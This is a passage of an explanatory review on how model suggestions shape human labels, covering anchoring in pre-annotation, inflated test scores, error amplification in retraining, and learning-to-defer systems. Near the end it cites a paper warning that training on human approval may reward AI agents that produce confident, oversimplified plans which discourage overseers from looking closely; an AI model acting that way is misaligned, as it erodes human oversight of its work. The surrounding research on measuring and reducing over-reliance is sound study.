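People used the AI's probabilities poorly mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would have added only 0.1. For the radiologists who read chest X-rays with CheXpert, the main problem was underuse of the AI's evidence. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

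The tie-break method might have been more accurate on this task, but it would have needed many more human answers. If errors were independent, people who are right 68.9% of the time and an AI that is right 73.3% of the time would together reach about 79% accuracy. Shared errors would reduce this advantage. The method would take an average of 1.4 human answers per statement, while the best policy in the experiment used less than 0.5.

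The best way to combine people's answers with the AI's depends on how accurate the AI is. In an August 2026 update, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, with web search on 5,000 of the statements, and it was right 86.4% of the time on its own. They predict that the best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy only to 86.7%, while having people decide every statement with the AI's probability in view would lower it to 83.0%. The tie-break method would reach at most about 84.5% with people as accurate as those in the 2024 experiment, unless their errors happened to offset the AI's. These predictions are based on how people used GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the new model's disagreements with the reference labels and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so some of its apparent errors were not errors.

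## How seeing a model's suggestion changes training labels

A wrong label can have wider effects than a wrong decision about one patient's X-ray, because developers may use the label to train and test many AI systems. Many labels now come from pre-annotation, in which a model suggests a label and an annotator accepts or corrects it. This one-step workflow can save a lot of work when the suggestions are good, but it also makes the labels resemble the model's output, including its mistakes.

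### How pre-annotation works

*NightIQA* (2026) describes a collection of night-time photographs labelled for image quality. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label each photograph first. If at least three agree, the software fills in their answer. Annotators then check the type of distortion, its severity and a written description, correct any mistakes, and pass disputed cases to a senior colleague. A random 10% of the finished labels go through a second check.

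Requiring the models to agree makes the suggestions more reliable. If each of four models were right on 80% of yes/no questions and their errors were independent, at least three would agree on 85% of the questions, and their shared answer would be right 97% of the time. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, so their shared answer is probably right less often than that. Annotators may also find a wrong answer harder to reject when several models support it, as people did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments.

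### Speed and accuracy

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) measured how much time model suggestions saved annotators in a pilot study. Eighteen volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, named each event and judged whether it was normal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggestions already added. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%).

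Suggestions save less time when most of the work is reading. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers chose themes for excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from a 2023 version of GPT-4. People who saw suggestions also had to rate the suggestions' helpfulness, which may explain the extra time, but there is no sign that they worked faster.

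Suggestions can also make labels more accurate if the model is better than the annotators, as in the running example. This is harder when the model is unsure, which is also when developers most need human annotators.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined such cases. Raters used an AI fact-checker to help them check facts in sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. For those 280 sentences, the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with none.

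Raters who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages were more accurate than raters without help when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Overall, raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were no more accurate than raters without help.

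When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, showing them the quoted evidence no longer helped. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the version that also showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only at the start of a project could therefore miss when it starts lowering accuracy.

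Another way to help annotators is to show them where the model is unsure. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people corrected the object positions a model had marked in images from a driving dataset. Those who also saw how uncertain the model was about each position produced more accurate labels without losing speed. This is only modest evidence, because the advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the quality of the model's original predictions.

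### Errors that annotators miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well 2,784 crowdworkers check suggestions. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a suggested value for one year and one "scope" (direct emissions, emissions from purchased electricity or other indirect emissions), which the worker had to mark correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and imitated errors that language models make on this task.

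The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. The results come from the other seven, three right and four wrong. Annotators judged about two-thirds of these seven correctly, only somewhat better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion. Their accuracy varied greatly with the kind of suggestion.

| Suggested value | Annotators who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
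| Wrong: misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong: number from another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: broke the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Right, but confirming it took specialist knowledge | 21% |

Annotators could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. For the other two suggestions, they had to understand the rules, and most annotators misjudged each one, so a majority vote would have kept a wrong value in one case and rejected a right one in the other. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

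Half of the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it incorrect. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong values, which is over-reliance, but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the annotators' characteristics.

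Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and suggest that one group of annotators could judge the suggestions while another corrects those the first group rejects. But the requirement did not make annotators' judgements less accurate overall. Since four of the seven suggestions were wrong, accuracy could rise only if the rate of wrong rejections fell by at least a third more than the rate of missed errors rose. This measure of accuracy also does not include whether the replacement values were right, though someone has to supply those values for the dataset.

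Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no difference to how annotators judged the other seven. This is surprising, because someone who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy should have estimated it at 80% after three right suggestions and 20% after three wrong ones. However, annotators had to spot the errors themselves, so many of those shown three wrong suggestions may not have realised they were wrong.

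A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no difference either. Beck and colleagues think annotators may already have been doing their best, or the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of performance. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the annotators a week before the task. Those with more negative views of AI wrongly rejected more suggestions, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and it might reverse with a model that is usually right, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more correct suggestions to reject.

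### Labels that move towards the model's

Pre-annotation has a larger effect when several labels could be reasonable. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, five annotators read each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted as a label if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, these majority labels included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. With suggestions, they included between 81% and 87%, depending on how the themes appeared on the screen. (In the published abstract, Schroeder and colleagues give a total of 350 annotators across all their experiments, while a longer version of the paper gives 410.)

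The most forceful design highlighted the suggested themes in advance. All five annotators then chose 38% of the suggested themes, compared with 8% when they worked without suggestions. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before, so they were probably still reading. They also felt more confident in their answers.

The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Without them, annotators gave only four excerpts the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data, making it the rarest of three personal motives. With suggestions, they gave it to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second. It's hard to say which count is closer to the truth, because annotators often disagreed with one another on this task and GPT-4 may have pointed out some mentions of data that they had missed.

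Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, found a similar shift among six analysts who assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans. Analysts working alone agreed with a language model's topics 54.6% of the time, and analysts who saw its suggestions agreed 73.4% of the time. The suggestions did not significantly change how often analysts used any topic, and Akter and colleagues conclude that analysts did not rely on the AI too much.

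The counts alone don't support that conclusion. An analyst could assign "attendance" to four passages both with and without suggestions, but choose a different four each time. The higher agreement suggests that the model influenced which passages received which topics. With only six analysts and 12 plans, the study could also have missed moderate changes in the counts.

Suggestions may have a stronger effect earlier, when analysts decide which topics to use. In the first part of the study, two analysts without AI produced a list of 15 topics, while two who had seen the model's list of eight produced only eight. All six analysts then agreed on a final list of 13. Five of these, including attendance, were missing from the model's list. Two people in the discussion had never seen that list, which may have helped the group find the topics the model had left out.

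In the video study, the suggestions mainly affected where annotators marked the start and end of events. With suggestions, start times varied 27% less and end times 42% less, while the variety of labels hardly changed. Annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and changed the label on half of the suggested segments. However, they never deleted a suggestion, so the model still strongly influenced which events they considered.

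Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that labels made with and without suggestions matched a human consensus about equally well. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built the consensus for each video from all six people's labels, including those made with suggestions. In an earlier version of *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), they concluded that the suggestions had not changed the meaning of the labels, but in the published version they caution that the study does not prove that all meaningful disagreement survived.

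Annotators in all three studies agreed with one another more when they saw suggestions, as did the radiologists at Mars who saw the AI's output first. This higher agreement may mean only that people accepted the same suggestions, though project managers often treat high agreement as a sign of good labels.

### Testing a model on labels it influenced

A model scores better against labels that resemble its own answers. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4's answers scored an average of 0.47 against the independent labels, and the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

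Some of this increase could be legitimate, because mistakes in the independent labels also count against the model. To separate the two effects, suppose that annotators' errors are independent and that each annotator behaves like the person in the running example. When that person disagrees with the model, they accept 16 of its 24 right answers and 6 of its 14 wrong ones.

| Source of the labels | Labels that are right | Model's apparent accuracy |
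|---|---|---|
| One annotator, no suggestions | 70% | 62% |
| One annotator, with suggestions | 80% | 84% |
| Majority of five, no suggestions | 84% | 70% |
| Majority of five, with suggestions | 86% | 93% |

With a single annotator, the suggestions improve the labels and bring the model's apparent accuracy closer to the true 80%. With five annotators, the suggestions still improve the labels slightly, but they make the model look far more accurate than it is. This overestimate grows with more annotators. With enough of them, independent labels would become almost perfect and the model would score its true 80% against them, while labels made with suggestions would reproduce nearly all of the model's errors and its score would be close to 100%.

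The difference arises because a majority vote cancels mistakes that annotators make separately but keeps those that most of them share. In this example, each annotator who sees a wrong suggestion gives the right answer only 40% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong. Real annotators share some errors even without suggestions, which would limit the benefit of adding annotators who work independently.

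Pre-annotation can therefore work well for training labels but poorly for test labels. Taking the suggestions from a model other than the one being tested solves only part of the problem. Llama averaged 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against people's independent labels. If two models tend to label a theme the same way, suggestions from one will also raise the other's score.

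### Warnings and requirements for evidence

The simplest remedy is to warn annotators about anchoring. In a third condition, Akter and colleagues showed analysts the model's suggestions and told them to be sceptical. Analysts' agreement with the model was 71.4% with the warning, only slightly below the 73.4% without it and still far above the 54.6% without suggestions. The two analysts who were warned also produced a list of topics that included seven of the model's eight, more than the two who saw the suggestions without a warning.

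Analysts also worked faster with the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 without it. But when they assigned topics, they always did the condition with the warning last, so practice may explain the difference. The study is too small to show that warnings never work, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

Asking people to find their own evidence seems more promising. Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, describes an experiment on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam used for university and visa applications. Duolingo's researchers published the experiment in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. One of the exam's AI systems flags unusual typing patterns, which may mean that a test taker is copying a text instead of composing one. Human proctors then watch the recording and decide whether to uphold the flag.

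The researchers took past exams in which nobody had cheated, added false alerts, and gave them to experienced proctors to review as ordinary work. The proctors rejected only 50% of the false alerts, although they regularly scored above 90% in the company's accuracy checks. If most alerts in such checks are genuine, a reviewer can score well by accepting nearly all of them. Planted errors are therefore a better test of whether reviewers are making their own judgments.

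Duolingo then changed its guidelines to describe AI alerts as preliminary, make clear that the proctor decides, and require independent evidence from the video before a proctor could uphold an alert. After the change, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts, but they also rejected 13% of the genuine ones, up from 9%.

These figures suggest that the proctors became better at telling genuine alerts from false ones. If accepting a genuine alert counts as a hit, their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. Greater suspicion of all alerts would not fully explain the change, because at the old d′, proctors who rejected 13% of genuine alerts would have rejected only about 59% of false ones.

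The change prevents 21 mistakes for every 100 false alerts and adds 4 for every 100 genuine ones, so it reduces mistakes overall if more than 16% of alerts are false. Lee reports a false-positive rate of 1% for the detector. If that means it flags 1% of honest test takers, and if 2% of test takers copy and it catches half of them, about half of its alerts would be false. The 2% and the half are invented for illustration, but they show how a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce many false alerts when cheating is rare. An exam provider might also consider a false accusation worse than a missed case of cheating.

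The researchers compared two studies done one after the other and did not randomly assign proctors to the guidelines, so other changes between the studies could have contributed to the difference in results. Fabricated alerts may also be easier to reject than real false alarms, because the detector had not flagged the typing in the exams given fabricated alerts.

Reviewers' decisions can also become misleading labels when one question covers two judgements. Lee gives the example of a detector that flags a hearing aid as headphones. A reviewer who answers "no" when asked whether the exam should be flagged treats the test taker fairly, but the company may record the answer as a mistake by the detector. Asking separately what the object is and whether it breaks the rules would avoid this.

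### Labelling before the suggestion appears

None of these experiments tested a two-step workflow. Schroeder, Akter and Gutiérrez and their colleagues compared people who saw suggestions with people who did not, while everyone in Beck's experiment saw them. Jain and colleagues tested ten conditions, but none had raters give a verdict before seeing the AI's material. These comparisons show how suggestions affect labels, but not whether annotators who label first and revise afterwards would keep the benefits and avoid the harm.

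No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators on a labelling project to see a model's suggestion either before or after giving their own label, and then compared the accuracy of the final labels. The Mars experiment comes closest. Its radiologists gave answers that resembled labels, but its aim was to study diagnosis.

Some projects already use the two-step order without testing it. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) labelled short texts in 11 languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age group or diet. One annotator per language labelled the texts before anyone considered a model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

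Labeling each text before seeing a model's suggestion reduces the risk of anchoring, but a model can still influence the labels if it helps write the instructions. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to help refine the definitions that the annotators applied. For some attributes, the new labels differed greatly from the old ones.

*RITE* (2026) uses a two-step procedure to check automatic labels of how AI shopping agents handle errors. Three people labelled each of 100 agent runs, then saw the automatic labels with the reasons for them and labelled the runs again. The researchers based their main results on people's first labels because the reasons might have influenced the second. The study had no group that saw the automatic labels from the start.

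Taking a second look or seeing a colleague's answer can make people's labels more alike, so a rise in agreement from the first answers to the second would not prove that a model caused it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people revised their own labels or another person's, apparently without any AI suggestions. On a film-rating task, agreement rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

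A proper test would therefore need four groups. The first would label the items once without suggestions, the second would see suggestions from the start, the third would label first and then revise after seeing suggestions, and the fourth would label first and then revise without seeing any. Researchers would need items with known answers, and they would have to measure time as well as accuracy, because labeling from scratch loses most of the time that pre-annotation saves.

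The same test is missing for preference ratings, in which people choose the better of two answers from a language model and developers use the choices to train it. The results may differ because annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, which suggests that people may be less firm about a first choice than a radiologist is about a diagnosis. The AI's reasons may also sway them more easily, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed how plausible people considered an answer. *Aligning to Illusions* proposes having annotators state their criteria before choosing, but does not test whether this makes preferences more stable.

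## What recorded first answers can teach the next model

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes how a hospital could set this up. A viewer shows the AI's marks on a scan, a radiologist edits or removes them, and a training server regularly collects the results to update the model. *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* proposes something similar for a program that identifies implanted electronic devices on chest X-rays before an MRI scan. Radiologists respond to the displayed labels with simple clicks, and the developers use those responses to retrain the program.

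In both designs, radiologists respond to an answer already on the screen, so the stored labels mix their judgement with the model's. Checks on a working system can have the same weakness. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that hospitals fairly commonly compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports. If the radiologists saw the AI's output before writing those reports, any AI error they accepted will count as a success for the AI.

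### Two sets of labels for 1,000 items

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 200 wrong. One group of reviewers sees its answers, accepts all the right ones and corrects half of the wrong ones. A second group labels the same questions without seeing the model's answers. Its error rate is 15%, both on the questions the model got right and on those it got wrong.

| | Reviewers who see the model's answer | Independent annotators |
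|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 900 | 850 |
| Model errors corrected | 100 | 170 |
| Model errors repeated | 100 | 30 |
| New human errors | 0 | 120 |
| Labels that match the model's answer | 900 | 710 |
| Model's apparent accuracy | 90% | 71% |

The reviewers' labels are more accurate, but every wrong label repeats one of the model's errors. A developer who tests the model against them will find only half of its errors and overestimate its accuracy by 10 points. Schroeder and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they scored GPT-4 against labels it had influenced. The independent labels reveal 170 of the 200 errors, but they also count the model as wrong on 120 items it got right.

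The developer can correct for those 120 items. If A is the model's true accuracy and e is the annotators' error rate, then

apparent accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

A = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80

Two annotators per item are enough to estimate the error rate e without an answer key. If each is wrong 15% of the time, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the items, and no other error rate below 50% gives that figure. Both calculations assume independent errors. If some items mislead everyone, the annotators will agree more often and seem more accurate than they are.

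The reviewers' labels don't allow a similar correction. A model that is right 90% of the time, with reviewers who catch every error, would produce the same record of 900 matches and 100 corrections. Distinguishing the two situations requires labels from outside the process.

Collecting several independent labels for each item reduces the noise. A majority vote of three annotators is right 94% of the time and gives an estimate of 76% for the model's accuracy. With five, the figures are 97% and 78%. Adding reviewers who see the model's answer doesn't help in the same way. If each has an even chance of spotting each error, the majority will still miss half of them, though having an expert check every item that any reviewer questioned would help. If everyone misses the same 100 errors, neither extra reviewers nor the expert check would help.

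The difference also matters for training. On the items that the old model got wrong, 85% of the independent labels are right, compared with only half of the reviewers' labels. A new model trained on the independent labels therefore has a good chance of learning the correct answer. If the items that the reviewers got wrong have something in common, such as a type of shadow that looks like a tumour, a model trained on their labels can learn the mistake as a rule.

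The choice of reference labels can also affect how helpful an AI seems. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified 50 medical images with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy by 4.9 points (from 60.4% to 65.3%) when judged by the dataset's original labels, and by 2.4 points (from 78.4% to 80.8%) when judged by an independent radiologist standard on the 27 unambiguous images. The smaller gain is only weak evidence that the original labels exaggerated the benefit, because most of those 27 images had the same right answer. On balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, the gain on those images was 4.6 points, almost as large as the gain under the original labels.

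### Errors that grow with each update

A model's errors can multiply if developers keep retraining it on data it has influenced. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with models that predicted which patients would die, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. A false prediction of death can come true if doctors believe it and give the patient palliative care instead of treatment. The researchers therefore changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the doctor followed the prediction.

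Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment, and the developer sets the model to flag no more than 20% of survivors by mistake. It flags 180, and all of them are recorded as deaths. The developer then retrains the model on these records alone. The new model flags patients like those 180, plus 20% of the 720 recorded survivors, which adds another 144. The true error rate has grown from 20% to 36%, or 324 of every 900 patients who could have survived, but the rate calculated from the records is still 20%.

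In the simulation, the false alarm rate kept rising even though the researchers reset the threshold after every update to hold that rate at 20%. The area under the ROC curve stayed stable in one of the tests because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and raising everyone's estimated risk doesn't change the ranking. A model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated with clean labels, but better than one updated with labels the model had influenced.

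Doctors who followed the model only some of the time slowed the rise in false alarms. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, later found that such corrections can help more than a similar reduction in the model's own false alarms. They compared a model with 20% false alarms, half of which people corrected at random, with a model that had 10% false alarms and no corrections. About the same number of wrong labels entered the data at the first update, but the model with corrections deteriorated less. Random corrections can catch any kind of false alarm, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. Real reviewers probably help less, because they tend to miss the most convincing errors.

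The 2022 paper also tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels afterwards. On income data, all three beat chance when the errors were random, but errors caused by the model were harder to find. On credit data, none beat chance at finding errors caused by the model. Keeping the original training data was a better safeguard. Frequent updates did much more damage when the researchers discarded old data as new data arrived.

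These simulations show what can happen under pessimistic assumptions, since most of the tests in the 2022 paper assume that people follow every wrong prediction. First answers can show which decisions the model changed, but they can't fully correct hospital data of this kind. Once a patient has received palliative care, nobody can observe what treatment would have achieved. Adam and colleagues recommend recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction for a random fraction of patients, then leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update.

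*EchoTrace* (2026) tested similar loops in recommender systems built on language models. Performance generally declined from round to round when all the new data came from users following the system's recommendations. When half came from users' real choices, one system's recall on a film-rating dataset improved by 24% between the first and fifth rounds. Biases and hallucinations remained but were usually weaker.

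*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who supervise AI agents may approve a plan quickly because its reasons sound fluent. If developers treat approval as success, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that discourage people from looking closely. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. None of these studies retrained one model on people's first answers and another on their final answers, which would be the most direct test of the value of first answers.

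### What each part of the record is good for

A two-step workflow can store several things for each item, and they suit different purposes.

| Stored information | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Measuring how often people and the model are wrong | Often less accurate than the final answer |
| Final answer | Deciding the case, as the best available estimate | Repeats model errors that the person accepted |
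| Disagreement | Choosing items for expert review | Misses errors that the person and the model share |
| Confidence | Weighting answers when combining them | Gives overconfident people too much weight |
| Time taken and changes made | Finding careless or rushed answers | Quick answers can also be expert ones |

Survey researchers call the time people take and the changes they make to their answers paradata. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommends collecting paradata along with annotators' confidence, using several annotators, and treating disagreement between them as information.

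Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to improve labels. In the 1,000-item example, the independent annotators and the model disagree on 290 items. If an expert settles all of these correctly, the number of correct labels will rise from 850 to 970. The reviewers who saw the model's answers disagree with it on only 100 items, and their labels for those items are already right, so an expert who checks them will improve nothing. The 100 remaining errors are among the items where the reviewers agreed with the model.

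However, labels corrected this way are biased in the model's favour. The expert corrects the 120 cases where the annotator was wrong and the model was right, but never sees the 30 where both were wrong. Measured against these labels, the model would appear to be right 83% of the time, when its true accuracy is 80%. To estimate how many errors were missed, the expert can also check a random sample of the 710 agreements. About 4% of them are wrong, so a sample of 100 should contain about four errors.

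Confidence helps when annotators disagree with one another. Suppose one person answers "yes" with 90% confidence and two others answer "no" with 60%. A majority vote gives "no". If all three are well calibrated, their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.9 / 0.1) / [(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4)] = 9 / 2.25 = 4

So "yes" has an 80% chance of being right. But if the first person is right only 75% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, which is typical of the overconfidence that Koriat and colleagues describe, the chance falls to 57%. A developer should check each person's confidence against known answers before using it as a weight. Confidence stated before people see the AI's answer is also more useful as a weight, because that answer can raise several people's confidence at once.

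### Teaching a model when to defer

First answers are especially useful for training a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. The simplest approach is to hand over the cases on which the model is least sure. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains why this can fail. A model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at it. The doctor may also be so good at diagnosing another disease that the model should defer even when it is fairly confident.

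Their method, called learning to defer, trains the system to minimise

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's loss on case i + sᵢ × person's loss on case i]

where sᵢ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers itself. The older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's loss with a fixed penalty for each deferral. The two are equivalent only when the person does equally well on every case.

Developers need to know how people answer without the model to calculate the person's loss, because a person who receives a deferred case in this system decides alone. Final answers from people who saw the model's output would be misleading. In the 1,000-item example, independent annotators are right on 170 of the 200 items that the model gets wrong, but the reviewers are right on only 100. A system trained on the reviewers' answers would underestimate people's accuracy on those items, where deferring is most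 useful. It would also overestimate their accuracy on the other 800 items, because the reviewers get all of them right but people working alone would get 120 wrong. If people will see the model's answer on deferred cases, though, developers should train the system on answers given under those conditions.

Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining real decisions, so they used partly synthetic ones. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had real human answers for two tasks. In the first, volunteers sorted images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers treated one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 as the truth. During training, they used the stored answers instead of asking a person, so they could try many rules for when to ask without recruiting anyone again.

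Wilder and colleagues trained the model and the rule for consulting people together, so that the model could specialise in items that people find hard. On the galaxy images, compared with training the model first and adding the rule afterwards, joint training reduced the combined penalty for errors and human answers by an average of 39% for the simplest network and about 9% for larger ones. A larger network can learn more of the whole task, so it benefits less from specialising.

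The second task was finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists working under time pressure made over 68% of their errors on 10% of the slides. The jointly trained model made no errors on those slides, while the separately trained model got 29% of them wrong. However, the jointly trained model made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. The total cost fell by only 2%, and only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, so about 13 were in the difficult group. The result illustrates well how a model can specialise, but it is weak evidence of how much specialising helps in medicine.

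A developer may not need every expert to label every item. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a small set of each expert's past decisions to predict how that expert would label the rest of the data. People's accuracy can also change over time, for example when they get tired, which is a good reason to store the time of each first answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this problem, but tested its method only on simulated experts.

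### Choosing which answers to collect

Developers can collect useful first answers without asking for one on every item. If a first answer takes an extra minute, requesting it for a random 10% of items adds an average of six seconds per item. If a model is right 80% of the time, a developer can use expert labels on 200 random items to estimate its accuracy to within about 5.5 percentage points. With single annotators who are wrong 15% of the time, the margin is about 9 points after correcting for their errors, and the developer would need around 525 items to match the experts' precision.

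The sample has to be random because people usually see a skewed selection of a model's answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that reveals whether the AI was right only for the answers sent to an expert. Suppose the model in the 1,000-item example sends people the 300 items it is least sure about, including 120 of its errors. The developer learns that the model is right on 60% of those items but nothing about the other 700, which contain 80 errors.

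Another option is to use independent labels for testing and AI-assisted labels for training. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* did this with scans of tumours from 22 patients. Two expert radiologists outlined the tumours from scratch for the eight patients in the test set. For the 14 in the training set, an AI drew the first outlines, then residents and the experts corrected them. The training data may still contain some of the AI's mistakes, but testing against the experts' independent outlines has a fair chance of revealing them.

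The independent sample should use the same form as the rest of the work, because the design of the form can change the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the share of items labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five versions of the same labelling task. A developer who compared labels from two forms could mistake such a difference for an effect of the AI.

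Independent labels are harder to collect for long texts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* discusses people who check the scores from an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. If they see the scores first, their corrections may carry the judge's bias back into it. Grading without seeing the scores avoids this but is slow, and people often interpret complex criteria differently. The article suggests having experts list the information a good answer needs and letting the AI search for it in the text. The list then serves as a first answer that is easier to give than a single score.

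The physicians' trial gave a reason to keep people's first answers out of a model's input, and that reason also applies to training. In the 1,000-item example, a new model that receives the annotators' first answers could reach 85% accuracy just by copying them, compared with the old model's 80%. But a model that only copied the annotators could not correct their mistakes.

Each stored answer should also cover only one judgement, as in the hearing-aid example from Lee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 headphone alerts, 60 show real headphones, 30 show hearing aids and 10 show neither. If reviewers record only whether to flag the exam, the detector seems to be right 60% of the time. If they record separately whether the detection was right and whether action is warranted, the developer can see that the detector correctly found something worn on the ear in 90 cases, 30 of which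 warranted no penalty. Radiologists could use the same two fields for a harmless nodule that the AI correctly found.

The software should keep recording what a person does after they accept an answer. Lee points out that someone may accept an AI's suggestion and then rewrite or delete it. If the software stores only the acceptance, it records a failed suggestion as a success. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark where an error was and add a short comment, as long as this was quick and part of their normal reading. These details would help a developer find recurring errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows for disease.

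*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could also use records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommends using the records only to decide when to defer. The image-sorting experiment on Upwork gives a practical reason for this limit, since workers took less of the AI's good advice when an employer could see how often they switched.

Even carefully collected first answers may become less independent over time, as they did among people who received constant advice in Noti and Chen's experiment. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that developers can keep AI-generated text out of their training data but can't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already influenced.
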